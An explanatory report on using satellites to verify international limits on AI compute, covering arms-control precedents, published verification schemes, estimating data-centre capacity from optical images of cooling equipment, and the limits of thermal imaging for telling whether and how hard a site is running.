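# Using satellites to monitor or govern AI computing on the ground: feasibility, latency and jurisdiction

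## What would it mean for satellites to monitor or govern AI computing on the ground?

Satellite monitoring of artificial intelligence (AI) computing would mean using satellites to check, or help enforce, compliance with rules on AI compute, which consists of the specialised chips that train and run AI and the data centres on Earth that house them. No international treaty currently limits AI compute, but a small research field studies how rival states could verify one. Its proposals include satellites because they can observe a country without its permission.

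Cold War arms control is the model. Soviet objections to on-site inspections had held up earlier agreements, and when the two superpowers accepted limits in the early 1970s, each relied on its own "national technical means" to check them. The phrase covered satellites, overflight photography, seismographs and intelligence-gathering, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found that some nuclear arms treaties relied only on satellites and presumably spies, while others added declarations and inspections. Counting missile silos from above is a fairly direct way to check a limit on missiles. A data centre is harder to check because it can be used to train a new model one month and answer customers' questions the next, while the building and the fans on its roof stay the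 same.

### Why compute, and what the rules would demand

Chips are easier for a regulator to control than the electricity, data or algorithms behind an AI model, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND. Electricity has countless other uses, while data and algorithms take up hardly any physical space. Chips also come through a narrow supply chain. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) counts fewer than 20 facilities that fabricate cutting-edge chips, and those facilities depend on a few specialised machines that governments can track.

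The largest installations are also easy to spot. Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio draws roughly 691 megawatts and has cost $18 billion to build, according to estimates by the research institute Epoch AI reported in Jacobs's *A new map reveals the true scale of America's AI data center boom*. The International Energy Agency expects annual electricity use by the world's data centres, AI and otherwise, to rise from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 950 in 2030, about as much as Japan uses, according to OKdiario's *Centros de datos bendecidos desde el espacio*.

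Rules on compute could limit facilities, training runs or where chips may be located. A facility limit restricts the number, size or location of data centres. For example, a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced in March 2026 would, as The Space Review reported, halt construction of new AI data centres in the United States until national safeguards exist. To check a facility limit, a verifier needs a rough estimate of every large site's capacity and confidence that the list of sites is complete, which is much harder to get.

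A training limit caps the arithmetic used to train a single model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. To enforce a training limit, a verifier has to learn what the chips computed, not just where they are. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where the draft treaty also originated, suggests in its *Summary* (2026) that data centres could log their chips' activity for later audit, or that inspectors could re-run a fraction of the work on hardware both sides trust or classify the work from outward signs such as power draw.

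A forbidden training run could be small. An H100, the Nvidia chip that many proposals use as a unit, sustains roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in training. A thousand of them would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 29 days and, with cooling, would draw one to two megawatts, less than 0.5% of the load at Prometheus. Sixteen would need about five years. The draft treaty prohibits concentrations of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. That many chips cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would fit in a small room.

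The United States already limits where high-end AI chips can go, through export controls that restrict sales to over a dozen countries. Checking compliance requires knowing where each chip is, even after its owner moves or resells it. Scher and Thiergart would base verification mainly on tracking chips from the factory onwards, and would rely less on searching for secret data centres. Their reasons are that developers are learning to spread one training run over several sites, and that only a small fraction of the world's tens of thousands of data centres are likely to hold AI chips.

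### Four parts a satellite could play

A satellite's most familiar role is as an observer. It uses a camera, heat sensor, radar or radio receiver to measure something on the ground from a distance, which engineers call remote sensing. An observer can help most with facility limits, because buildings, substations and cooling equipment stand in the open.

A satellite could also relay data between chips and a verifier and supply both with accurate time, which could help enforce limits on where chips may be located. In delay-based location verification, a trusted device at a known position (a landmark) sends a chip a challenge and times the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. Scher and Thiergart describe this method with ground servers as landmarks. Satellites could carry the messages or act as landmarks themselves.

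As a host of trusted hardware, a satellite would carry a tamper-resistant computer that stores secret keys, keeps records or signs statements for two rival parties. On the ground, whoever owns the building could eventually open the computer. Putting it in orbit keeps it out of most people's physical reach, but offers little extra assurance to a party that distrusts the people who designed, built and launched it.

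Finally, a satellite could transmit renewed permissions to chips. Under offline licensing, a chip runs only while it holds a valid signed permission, and each permission expires.

A satellite can photograph data centres even if the country below refuses all cooperation. For any other job, someone has to fit the chips, or equipment beside them, with keys, software and a route to an antenna, and stop the owner from removing them.

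### Monitoring and enforcement

Monitoring, which finds breaches, and enforcement, which stops or punishes them, usually belong to different bodies. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, reports apparent violations to the United Nations Security Council and leaves the response to states. For AI, Baker and colleagues list possible responses ranging from sanctions and export controls to cyber or physical attack. States could take any of these steps in response to a satellite image, but would need other means to carry them out.

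Permissions make monitoring and governing harder to separate. If a chip stops working when its licence runs out, the system that checks compliance also imposes the penalty, without involving diplomats or a court. Baker and colleagues see this as an advantage, but also as a danger because whoever controls the licences could abuse them. They suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

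The level of certainty that monitoring must provide is a political question as well as a technical one. An essay in War on the Rocks recounts that when the United States and the Soviet Union argued over the number of on-site inspections for a nuclear test ban, each side's figure reflected how much doubt its government would accept. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed in 1963 left out underground tests, the category that needed intrusive checks.

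### Orbits, constellations and ground stations

A satellite in low Earth orbit (LEO), up to about 2,000 km high, circles the planet in roughly 90 to 130 minutes. Its period is T = 2π√(a³/μ), where a is the satellite's distance from the Earth's centre and μ, about 398,600 km³/s², expresses the strength of the Earth's gravity. At 550 km, a common height for communication satellites, T is about 96 minutes. A satellite at that height stays above the horizon at any one site for at most about twelve minutes per pass. Because the Earth turns beneath the orbit, the satellite may not rise above that site's horizon on its next circuit.

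Operators get round this by using constellations, which are groups of satellites that work together. Adding satellites shortens the revisit time, the interval between two chances to observe the same place. Scientific American reported about 14,000 active satellites in early 2026, around two-thirds of them SpaceX's. Most of those carry internet traffic and have no camera suited to inspecting buildings.

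A satellite in geostationary orbit, 35,786 km above the equator, matches the Earth's rotation and so stays over one point. It always has about 40 per cent of the globe in view, but never the poles. It is some 65 times farther from the ground than a satellite at 550 km, so its pictures show less detail and its messages take longer to arrive.

Satellites in either orbit depend on ground stations, the antennas through which operators send commands and collect data. A satellite with no station in view must store its data or send them to another satellite over an inter-satellite link, usually a laser. Every ground station is on some state's territory, so a government can switch off parts of a satellite network.

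Data centres in orbit are a separate subject. SpaceX has proposed up to a million satellites that would do AI computing in space, which would move the computing that needs governing into orbit and leave data centres on Earth unchanged. *Space AI Infrastructure* (2026) distinguishes communication constellations, which fly freely in low orbit and connect users, from space data centres, which would fly in tight formation along orbits that keep their solar panels in sunlight. A verifier sending messages or permissions to chips on the ground would want something like a communication constellation.

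### Where satellites stand in the published schemes

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten methods by the access each requires. Remote sensing is the only one it assigns to satellites. The last column below is this report's inference from the paper's classes.

| Class | What it requires | Methods | Possible part for a satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
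| National technical means | Little or nothing from the suspected state | Remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence | Observer |
| Access-dependent | The state's permission to enter | Inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers | Observer, helping inspectors choose sites |
| Hardware-dependent | Agreed rules on chip design, with manufacturers taking part | Chip location tracking, chip-based reporting | Messenger and timekeeper, host of trusted hardware, deliverer of permissions |

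The classes overlap in practice. The IAEA already uses satellite images to evaluate states' declarations and plan inspections. Treaties can also make satellite observation more effective. Wasil and colleagues, for example, point to the START nuclear treaties as a model for commitments not to interfere with the other side's satellites.

Baker and colleagues rate satellite images lower, because they ask which methods would hold up against a state determined to hide a violation. They divide the verifier's work into four checks: that declared computing happened as declared, that it obeyed the rules, that known data centres ran nothing large on the side, and that no large cluster of chips is missing from the declarations. A "layer", in their terms, is a set of similar methods that could complete all four checks unaided. They find six:

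- security features inside AI chips
- taps on the network between chips
- analog sensors, such as power meters, attached to the hardware
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence activities

Satellite images are not on the list. They appear among 15 supplementary mechanisms, which either cannot complete any of the checks or are plainly possible to evade. (The intelligence layer does include intercepted signals, some of which satellites collect, so spacecraft are not wholly outside the six.)

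In their framework, a violator will pick whichever of the four checks is least likely to catch them, so if the checks detect a violation with probabilities p₁ to p₄, the whole system detects it with a probability of about min(p₁, p₂, p₃, p₄). Better satellite images mainly raise the probability of detecting missing clusters, so they improve the whole system much only while that probability is the lowest of the four. A method that a state can evade may still help, because evasion leaves traces. For example, a government that builds a data centre underwater to hide it from satellites may have to hire one of the few companies that know how, and an employee there may reveal the project.

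Scher and Thiergart classify satellite imagery under national intelligence operations. They rate its feasibility as high and think it could be ready within a year, compared with two to four years for locating chips by timed signals. But they doubt that imagery can be used to distinguish AI data centres from other data centres, and warn that data centres may be hard to distinguish from other industrial buildings. The three schemes differ less than their rankings suggest. In all three, satellites are expected to help find large sites, and none relies on satellites to establish what the chips inside are doing.

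### What exists and what is inference

Satellites currently act only as observers, and there is no treaty for them to check. Epoch AI's public map combines satellite images with building permits to estimate the size of large American AI sites. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared images of two sites, one in the United Arab Emirates and one in Memphis, Tennessee, with what companies had announced, and found inconsistencies. The commercial operator SatVu (2025) released a thermal image, with a resolution of 3.5 metres, of a working bitcoin-mining data centre in Texas. These projects show that private groups can already do some of what once took an intelligence agency. They are weak evidence of what satellites could reveal about a government that is trying to hide, since Epoch AI also had building permits for the American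 sites on its map.

No published proposal for a satellite network dedicated to governing AI appears to exist. The closest proposal is for nuclear arms control. *AI and Satellites Proposed to Replace Expired Nuclear Treaties* (2026), a short summary of a WIRED article, describes a network that would monitor missile silos, bomber bases and submarine ports, with AI software flagging suspicious changes for human experts from both countries and from international bodies. The purpose of those sites is already known. Work on AI verification has concentrated on equipment inside data centres. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) describes a system for use between rival states, which engineers could quickly retrofit to existing data centres.

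The case for the other parts rests on related technologies. Satellite internet and navigation services can already send messages and time signals almost anywhere, but a chip's owner might block them. The case for trusted hardware in orbit is based on research on secure computing. Satellite-delivered permissions would combine an existing broadcasting technique with a licensing design that still needs chips able to resist tampering by a state. Baker and colleagues doubt that the current or next generation of AI chips will be that secure.

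## What can satellite pictures show about a data centre?

Analysts who monitor data centres by satellite mostly use optical images, which record reflected sunlight. If they know where a data centre is, they can see how big it is and how far construction has got, and estimate roughly how much electricity it can use. To work out how many chips are inside, they also need information that no satellite camera collects.

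### Resolution and price

Imagery companies describe resolution by the length of ground that one pixel covers, so each pixel in a 50-centimetre image covers a square 50 centimetres on a side. The Federation of American Scientists calls anything finer than one metre high resolution. An object must span several pixels before anyone can tell what it is. Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, has cooling fans 5.5 metres across. In a 10-metre image, each fan fills about a quarter of one pixel. At 50 centimetres it is 11 pixels wide, and at 30 centimetres it is 18.

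Optics limit the smallest detail a telescope can separate to about 1.22λh/D, where λ is the wavelength of the light, h is the distance to the ground and D is the width of the telescope's mirror. For green light and a satellite 500 km up, a resolution of 30 centimetres requires a mirror at least 1.1 metres wide. Satellites that inspect buildings fly low because the same mirror in geostationary orbit could separate only objects more than 21 metres apart, and achieving 30-centimetre resolution from there would require a mirror 80 metres wide.

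| Pixel size | Usual source | What shows at a data centre |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | Sentinel-2, a European satellite system whose images are free | Cleared land, new roads, outlines of large buildings, roofs going on |
| 50 cm | Commercial operators such as Airbus and Vantor | Data halls, substations, gas turbines, rows of backup generators, cooling towers |
| 30 cm or finer | The sharpest commercial satellite images, and aircraft | Small fans on chillers, and the number of fans on each cooling unit |

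The Federation of American Scientists estimates that commercial images cost roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, depending on the operator, place and resolution. A recent high-resolution image costs from hundreds to several thousand dollars. The area to be photographed varies a lot between sites. Epoch AI lists Colossus, the data centre that the AI company xAI built in Memphis, at 0.39 square kilometres and Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana at 11 square kilometres.

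The Federation considers these prices often prohibitive, and they may be for a residents' group, but a government could easily afford them. Buying a monthly $3,000 image of each of the 96 sites that Epoch AI covers would cost about $3.5 million a year. Clouds and smoke are a harder problem, because an optical satellite can't photograph a site until they clear.

### The parts that show from above

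The data hall, which holds the chips, is generally the largest building on the site and has a flat, pale roof. Many warehouses have similar roofs, so analysts also look at what surrounds the building. If there are only lorries and loading bays, it is probably a warehouse. Epoch AI's *Methodology* says that cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation together mark out a modern AI data centre.

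Cooling equipment is the most informative feature to look for because nearly all the electricity that chips draw ends up as heat. Cooling towers, which release heat from water into the air, appear as rectangular blocks with large round fan openings. Air-cooled chillers are smaller boxes with a grid of little fans on top. Water-cooled chillers are usually indoors, out of sight.

Backup generators, mostly diesel, are long, thin boxes without fans, set in rows beside the hall. Gas turbines, which some sites use for their main power supply, are larger and have exhaust stacks that look like circles from above. An American substation is typically a grey slab crowded with steel frames and transformers. In the United Arab Emirates, the same equipment may be inside a building to protect it from the heat. Epoch AI has found that Chinese substations are often covered too, though cables still come out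 of them.

Any of these clues can mislead. A data centre may get its power from a plant many kilometres away, and a substation next door may serve somebody else.

A series of pictures is more useful than a single one because analysts can follow a site from cleared ground through foundations, steel frame and roof to the arrival of cooling and electrical equipment. The Federation of American Scientists says that pictures taken before the roof goes on may show how the rows of computer racks will run, which could help in estimating capacity. A verifier who became interested in a site only after its completion would have to rely on any pictures satellites had happened to take before the roof went on.

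### From cooling fans to chips

Epoch AI turns these observations into estimates of power and computing capacity. Its analysts identify the type of cooling equipment and count the units and fans. They use the number of fans, their diameter and the unit's floor area to estimate how much heat each unit can remove. The estimate comes from a statistical model that Epoch AI fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products.

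The next step is from heat to electricity:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is the power the computing equipment can draw. Facility power adds cooling, lighting and electrical losses. PUE (power usage effectiveness) is facility power divided by IT power. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for large cloud companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for others, unless it has better evidence. The cooling overhead accounts for the heat that the cooling system also removes from power supplies and lights, so cooling capacity should lie between IT power and facility power.

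Finally, the analysts divide IT power by the power needed to run one chip:

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

The server overhead covers processors, memory and networking inside the server, and the IT overhead covers computing equipment outside it. The formula requires the type of chip, which can't be identified from the photograph. Epoch AI usually infers it from separate estimates of which company owns which chips, assuming that chips go into service about three months after they are sold.

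One building at Google's Omaha site has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and Epoch AI's model estimates their total cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts. A permit for the site lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute. The industry's usual conversion (three gallons per minute for each "ton" of cooling, and 4,396 watts per ton) turns that into 211.7 megawatts, within 1% of the model's estimate. The match is slightly weaker evidence of the model's accuracy than it appears, because Epoch AI has tuned the model against sites where it had reference figures.

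The table extends the estimate to chips. It assumes a cooling overhead of 1.1, the midpoint of the plausible range for a site with a PUE of 1.2. It also assumes 1.19 kilowatts of IT power per H100-equivalent, a ratio taken from Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, which estimates 237 megawatts of IT power and 199,000 H100-equivalents for the whole site. That ratio is an average over four types of Google's own chips.

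| Step | Assumption | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the fans | Sharp image, equipment correctly identified | 14 fans | None |
| Heat removed | Epoch AI's cooling model | 210.5 MW | 105–421 MW |
| IT power | Cooling overhead of 1.1 | 191 MW | 137–268 MW |
| Facility power | Peak PUE of 1.2 | 230 MW | 164–321 MW |
| Computing capacity, owner known | 1.19 kW per H100-equivalent | 161,000 | 115,000–225,000 |
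| Computing capacity, owner unknown | 0.86 to 1.39 kW per H100-equivalent | – | 98,000–312,000 |

The range for heat is the widest that equipment specifications allow, because the same cooling unit can remove up to twice as much heat as the model predicts, or half as much, depending on how its operator runs it. In practice the errors have been smaller. Epoch AI reports that its model's predictions fell between 77% and 118% of reference values, and that 80% of its estimates of IT power should be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. The table uses that factor from the third row on. (An earlier version was slightly looser. PurePC's *Satelity zdemaskują ukryte fabryki AI* reported an 80% range of 66% to 150%.)

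In the last row, the analyst has the photograph but does not know whose building it is. The two ends of the range come from Epoch AI's figures for xAI's sites, which are about 1.39 kilowatts for each H100 and 0.86 kilowatts per H100-equivalent for Nvidia's newer GB200 systems. Not knowing the chip's generation widens the range from a factor of two to a factor of three.

Whether a threefold uncertainty matters depends on the rule. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for each H100-equivalent, this building could reach the draft treaty's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in two to seven hours. Either way, it is far too large to leave unmonitored. But if a treaty capped each site at 200,000 H100-equivalents, inspectors could not tell from the photograph whether this building complied.

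### How well the estimates have held up

The Colossus site in Memphis has had more outside checks than most. The Federation of American Scientists reports that Epoch AI estimated the site's capacity from its cooling equipment at roughly 200 to 500 megawatts, compared with a published figure of 300 megawatts. The published figure falls within the estimate, but the range is so wide that this is weak evidence of the method's accuracy. The comparison was also not independent, because the Federation's author had worked on Epoch AI's satellite analysis.

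The site's substations gave a closer figure. The local utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water, had marked two of them on a satellite image, one of 8 megawatts and a planned one of 150. A third, visible in later images, was about the same size as the second, so the author inferred another 150 megawatts, which matched the additional supply the utility had announced. The method worked because the utility had already published the capacity of a similar substation.

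Since then, company documents have allowed better tests. In September 2025 a satellite image of Colossus 2, xAI's second Memphis site, showed 121 air-cooled chillers, enough to support about 200 megawatts according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. SpaceX's filing for its stock market listing describes a first cluster of about 110,000 GB200 processors with 210 megawatts of "compute power". Epoch AI takes that to mean the servers alone and puts total IT power at 239 megawatts, so the estimate from the chillers was about 16% too low. By June 2026 the site had grown roughly fourfold, and its cooling equipment implied about 850 megawatts of IT power, compared with the 946 that Epoch AI derived from the filing. These are good results for a method based on counting fans, although Elon Musk's posts had already disclosed the number of chips in the first cluster.

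The date of the picture also matters. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* records that in September 2025 workers at the older site were replacing chillers with cooling towers. Epoch AI cut its estimate of IT power from 340 megawatts to 268, then restored it in November, when it expected a third substation to be supplying the building. The Federation analysed an image from 19 October, in the middle of the changeover. In May 2026 Anthropic, which had agreed to use the whole site, gave the site's capacity as more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 chips.

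Misidentifying equipment can cause much larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI at first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. It caught the mistake because its model's estimate of 1.5 gigawatts was implausible for a building of that size, but it might have missed a less extreme error.

Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. A full count of a building's cooling equipment gives an upper limit on the power it can use, because the equipment has to remove the heat that power produces. The limit is unreliable if some of the equipment is hidden. Epoch AI expects designs like Amazon's to become less practical as chips are packed more densely, but that forecast is about commercial builders, and a government with something to conceal might accept the extra cost.

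Epoch AI guards against such errors by combining sources. For each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, it had six estimates of facility power, some from company reports and others from its own models. They ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI settled on 147. Air-quality permits are often the best guide to what a company plans to build, while images show what it has installed. An analyst without the permits and company reports has to work with the wider range.

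### Checking what companies say

Analysts can answer some questions from pictures without any model. In October 2024 Khazna, a data centre company in the United Arab Emirates, announced a 100-megawatt site at Ajman and said that work had begun. The Federation of American Scientists confirmed that it had, using a free Sentinel-2 image taken the day before the announcement. Even at 10 metres per pixel, the image showed the outline of the site and a dark line of disturbed earth. A sharper image a month later showed that the line was a road under construction.

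On 21 April 2025 Khazna reported that the "steel structures" were complete, but satellite images indicate that they were not, at least not in any obvious sense. An image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations. It was taken 18 days before the press release, so on its own it leaves a little room for doubt, but later images leave less. In late May and June the site was still largely foundations, and on 22 August the visible steelwork was only nearing completion, with the eastern end still bare. The Federation allows that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures".

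The images also cast doubt on the timetable. Khazna had promised that the site would be operational by the third quarter of 2025. In April 2025 it said that an "initial project phase" would end in December 2026, which fits the images much better.

According to the Federation of American Scientists, xAI had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at its Colossus data centre but had 35 on the site by April 2025. An aircraft flight commissioned for the purpose revealed the extra turbines. xAI began to remove them after public complaints, and in July it won approval for 15 permanent ones. A satellite image from October shows 12 turbines.

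The Federation argues that a satellite image could have revealed the breach just as well as an aerial photograph. This is probably right, since turbines are large, their exhaust stacks are distinctive, and satellite images were used for the later count. But the case shows only that a satellite can confirm a number once people know what to look for. The difference between satellites and aircraft matters more for a treaty between rivals, because a foreign aircraft, unlike a satellite, would need permission for the flight.

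In both cases the check worked because somebody had made a precise public statement to compare with the picture. A treaty could produce such statements by requiring each state to declare the size, cooling equipment and power supply of its sites.

### How much of the world's AI compute has Epoch AI mapped?

Press reports disagree about how much of the world's AI compute Epoch AI's map covered when it appeared in November 2025. Jacobs, writing for TechSpot, reported that the map left out about 15% of the AI compute delivered worldwide, while PurePC reported that it covered 15%.

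PurePC was right. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) says that the 13 American sites then on the map held about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents delivered to customers. That is 17%, which Epoch AI rounded to about 15%, so the map was missing around 85% of the total. The confusion probably came from Epoch AI's website, which, as quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, described "this subset" as an estimated 15% of AI compute. Jacobs seems to have taken the subset to be the hidden sites.

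Coverage has grown quickly since then. On 3 December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the database covered 46% of the AI computing capacity in service worldwide, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The interval is wide partly because the worldwide total is itself estimated from chip sales. The 96 sites now in the database have a combined IT power of 15.1 gigawatts, according to Epoch AI, and most are in the United States.

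The database leaves out most sites that opened before 2024, and Epoch AI warns that the many data centres below 100 megawatts could together hold a significant share of AI compute. Epoch AI also learned of many sites from news reports, company announcements and other databases before examining them in overhead images, so the 46% is weak evidence of how well satellites alone could find a site that nobody had mentioned.

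### The case against relying on pictures

Late in 2024, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power. According to the Federation of American Scientists, they said that the number of chips, the type of chip and the level of power consumption are all hard to determine from a picture. The Federation concedes that cameras cannot see chips or anything else indoors, but says that images still provide an independent check on visible equipment and construction, and are good enough for broad estimates of capacity.

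The evidence since then supports Heim and Pilz on chips. Epoch AI's chip counts are often good, but it gets the type of chip from ownership records and company statements. Without those sources, which a secretive government could withhold, the photograph of the Omaha building is consistent with anything from 98,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents, or with no AI chips at all. Scher and Thiergart accept that the cooling for AI chips might look distinctive, particularly where the newest ones need liquid cooling. But they expect that a state could hide the difference fairly easily, and some high-performance chips can run on air cooling.

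The Federation is more convincing than Heim and Pilz on whether satellite pictures can show a data centre's power capacity. The checks at Colossus 2 came within about 16% of figures derived from the company's own filing, closer than Heim and Pilz's scepticism would suggest. But those checks come from a country where builders compete to announce the largest site and have little reason to disguise their cooling towers.

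A picture of cooling equipment shows only the most power a site could use, not how much it is using. Epoch AI estimates that the data centres it studies draw on average 60% to 80% of their capacity. A newly finished hall with no chips would draw almost no power, but it might look the same as a full one in a satellite picture.

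## Can satellites tell whether a data centre is running, and what it is computing?

A satellite with a heat sensor can probably tell whether a large data centre is running, because the site has to get rid of the heat that computing produces. Nobody has shown publicly that such a satellite can measure how heavily the site is being used, and the heat cannot be used to work out what the chips are computing.

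Ordinary photographs often don't show whether a finished building is in use. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) lists four of the site's buildings as structurally complete and roofed but not yet confirmed to be operating. According to the Federation of American Scientists, parked vehicles may be the only visible sign of activity once construction ends, and they suggest only that staff are there.

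### Where the heat goes

Every surface emits infrared radiation, and emits more as it warms. An ideal emitter at absolute temperature T gives off σT⁴ watts per square metre, where σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. At 300 K (27 °C) that is 459 watts. The rate of increase is 4σT³, so near 300 K each extra degree adds about 6 watts per square metre. Thermal cameras on satellites measure these differences in two wavelength bands that pass through air, roughly 3 to 5 micrometres (mid-wave infrared) and 8 to 14 micrometres (long-wave infrared).

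Khazna's planned 100-megawatt site at Ajman has a footprint of 100,000 square metres. Nearly all its electricity would become heat, so at full load it would release 1,000 watts per square metre, about as much as full sunlight delivers. If the roof had to radiate all that heat on top of its normal emission, it would reach about 127 °C. Real roofs stay far cooler because the cooling system removes almost all the heat as warm air or water vapour.

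Arizona State University researchers found that air-cooled condensers at data centres blow out air 8 to 14 °C warmer than the surroundings (ASU News, *Turning down the heat from data centers*, 2026). To shed 100 megawatts at those temperatures, a site has to move 7 to 13 tonnes of air every second. Cooling towers could remove the same heat by evaporating about 40 litres of water a second. Warm air is nearly transparent at the wavelengths a thermal camera uses, so the camera mostly detects solid equipment along the heat's path, such as coils, fan housings and pipes.

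The roof itself is a poor guide. Suppose the whole Ajman roof warmed by one degree. The extra radiation would be 0.6 megawatts, or 0.6% of the site's load, so an analyst can't add up the infrared and read off the power. The heat in the exhaust air follows a different formula:

Power = mass of air per second × heat capacity of air × temperature rise

A camera might give a rough idea of the temperature rise from the coils, but it doesn't measure the airflow. Counting the warm cooling units could overstate the load, because an operator has good reason to keep every fan turning slowly when the site is half loaded. A fan's power use rises roughly with the cube of its speed, so two fans at half speed move as much air as one at full speed while using a quarter of the electricity.

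Sunlight and building materials add further errors. At midday the sun can heat a roof as strongly as the computers could, and a dark roof will look warmer than a pale one whatever is underneath. A roof that emits 5% less infrared than the analyst assumes can look almost 4 degrees colder than it is. In *HeatMat* (2026), a simulation of Detroit and an image from Landsat, an American satellite programme, disagreed on absolute temperatures, possibly because corrections of this kind were missing. Comparing a site with itself over time, preferably at night, avoids much of the problem.

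### What thermal images of data centres have shown

Published images range from blurs larger than a building to pictures that may show individual cooling units. None of the three images below comes with a measurement of the site's power use at the time.

| Image | Pixel size | Pixels covering a 100,000 m² site | When taken | What it showed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MODIS, thousands of sites | 500 m | 0.4 | Monthly averages, 2004–2024 | Ground about 2 °C warmer after opening |
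| Landsat 8, QTS Atlanta 1 | 100 m | 10 | January to June 2022 | Site warmer than its surroundings |
| SatVu, Rockdale, Texas | 3.5 m | About 8,200 | Probably 2023, hour not given | Warm chillers, transformers and electrical yards |

*The data heat island effect* (Marinoni, Lio' and colleagues, 2026) used readings from MODIS, a NASA sensor, to track ground temperatures around data centres outside dense cities. It reported warming as far as 10 km away. If waste heat were the cause, anyone could detect a working data centre with free, coarse data.

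Waste heat is almost certainly not the cause of the warming reported within 1.6 km of data centres. The blogger Andy Masley points out that roofs and paving are 20 °C or more hotter than grass on a sunny day, so covering a tenth of a 500-metre square with them raises its average temperature by 2 °C, whatever the building is used for. He calculates that waste heat from a 100-megawatt site could account for only 1–3% of the reported warming.

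Masley says he can't explain why the average temperature jumps when a site opens instead of rising gradually during construction. But waste heat doesn't explain the jump well either, since operators usually fill a data centre with servers over months. The Arizona measurements also support him. The team drove cars with temperature sensors around four sites of 36 to 169 megawatts and found that air downwind was only 0.7 to 0.9 °C warmer on average than air upwind. They could detect this warming only within about 500 metres of the site.

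The Landsat image has a similar weakness. A University of Wisconsin–Madison poster (Friedland, 2025) showed that the Atlanta data centre stood out from its surroundings, but large roofs often do. The poster does not compare the building with an empty data centre or with itself before it opened.

The Rockdale image, at 3.5 metres per pixel, is much more promising. SatVu says it shows which parts of the bitcoin mine are active and which are dormant. The company described the activity as "near-real-time", but released the image in December 2025, when it had no working satellite. Space.com's *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* reported that the image most likely dates from 2023, before SatVu's first satellite, HotSat-1, failed. Riot Platforms has a mine in Rockdale that uses 700 megawatts, but SatVu did not name the site. Even if the image shows Riot's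 mine, an analyst could not use that figure to work out how much power the mine was drawing when the satellite passed.

### What HotSat-2 can and cannot do

SatVu's replacement satellite, HotSat-2, reached orbit on 30 March 2026 and began commercial operations on 29 June, according to SlashGear's *This UK Satellite's Thermal Camera Raises Major Privacy Concerns*. *HOTSAT-2*, an entry in the World Meteorological Organization's OSCAR satellite database, listed it as operational on 1 July, at a height of 512 km. It crosses the equator around noon and midnight local time. The midnight passes should be better for judging waste heat, although some of the sun's heat remains after dark. SatNow's *SatVu Begins Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Imaging Satellite* describes a night image of Riyadh in which the roads are still giving off stored heat.

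SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026) says that its HotSat-2 satellite imaged a Cuban refinery on 25 April, two days before the government announced its first products refined from domestic crude. That is decent evidence that thermal images can reveal activity early, but a refinery is an easier target than a data centre. A refinery heats oil to hundreds of degrees, while the exhaust from a data centre's chiller may be only about ten degrees warmer than the air.

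Stanford HAI's *Thermal Satellite Imagery for the Detection and Monitoring of Nuclear Weapons* (2024) describes a more independent test. Analysts at Stanford University combined HotSat-1 images with ordinary satellite pictures and public information, and concluded that a dormant North Korean nuclear reactor was probably running again. A large data centre starting up would probably be detectable in a similar way, because equipment that was cold begins to give off tens of megawatts of heat. SatVu's Thomas Cobti told Payload, a space-industry publication, that the company can see when data centres switch on their air conditioning.

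Some of the company's other claims go too far. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) promises monitoring around the clock "regardless of weather". Thick cloud blocks infrared, although infrared can pass through a good deal of smoke because smoke particles are mostly smaller than its wavelength. A single satellite in low orbit also sees any one site only briefly. When HotSat-2 launched, SatVu planned another launch in 2026 and eventually eight satellites, which would allow more frequent observations. SlashGear notes that the camera also cannot see through walls.

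SatVu calls thermal data the only source of "a definitive answer" on how much of a site's capacity is in use, in its announcement of the first HotSat-2 images (reproduced in ADS's *SatVu releases first light imagery from HotSat-2*). No public test appears to support this for data centres. A good test would be fairly simple to arrange. A willing operator could run a site at several loads on different nights, and analysts could estimate each load from the images before seeing the meter readings.

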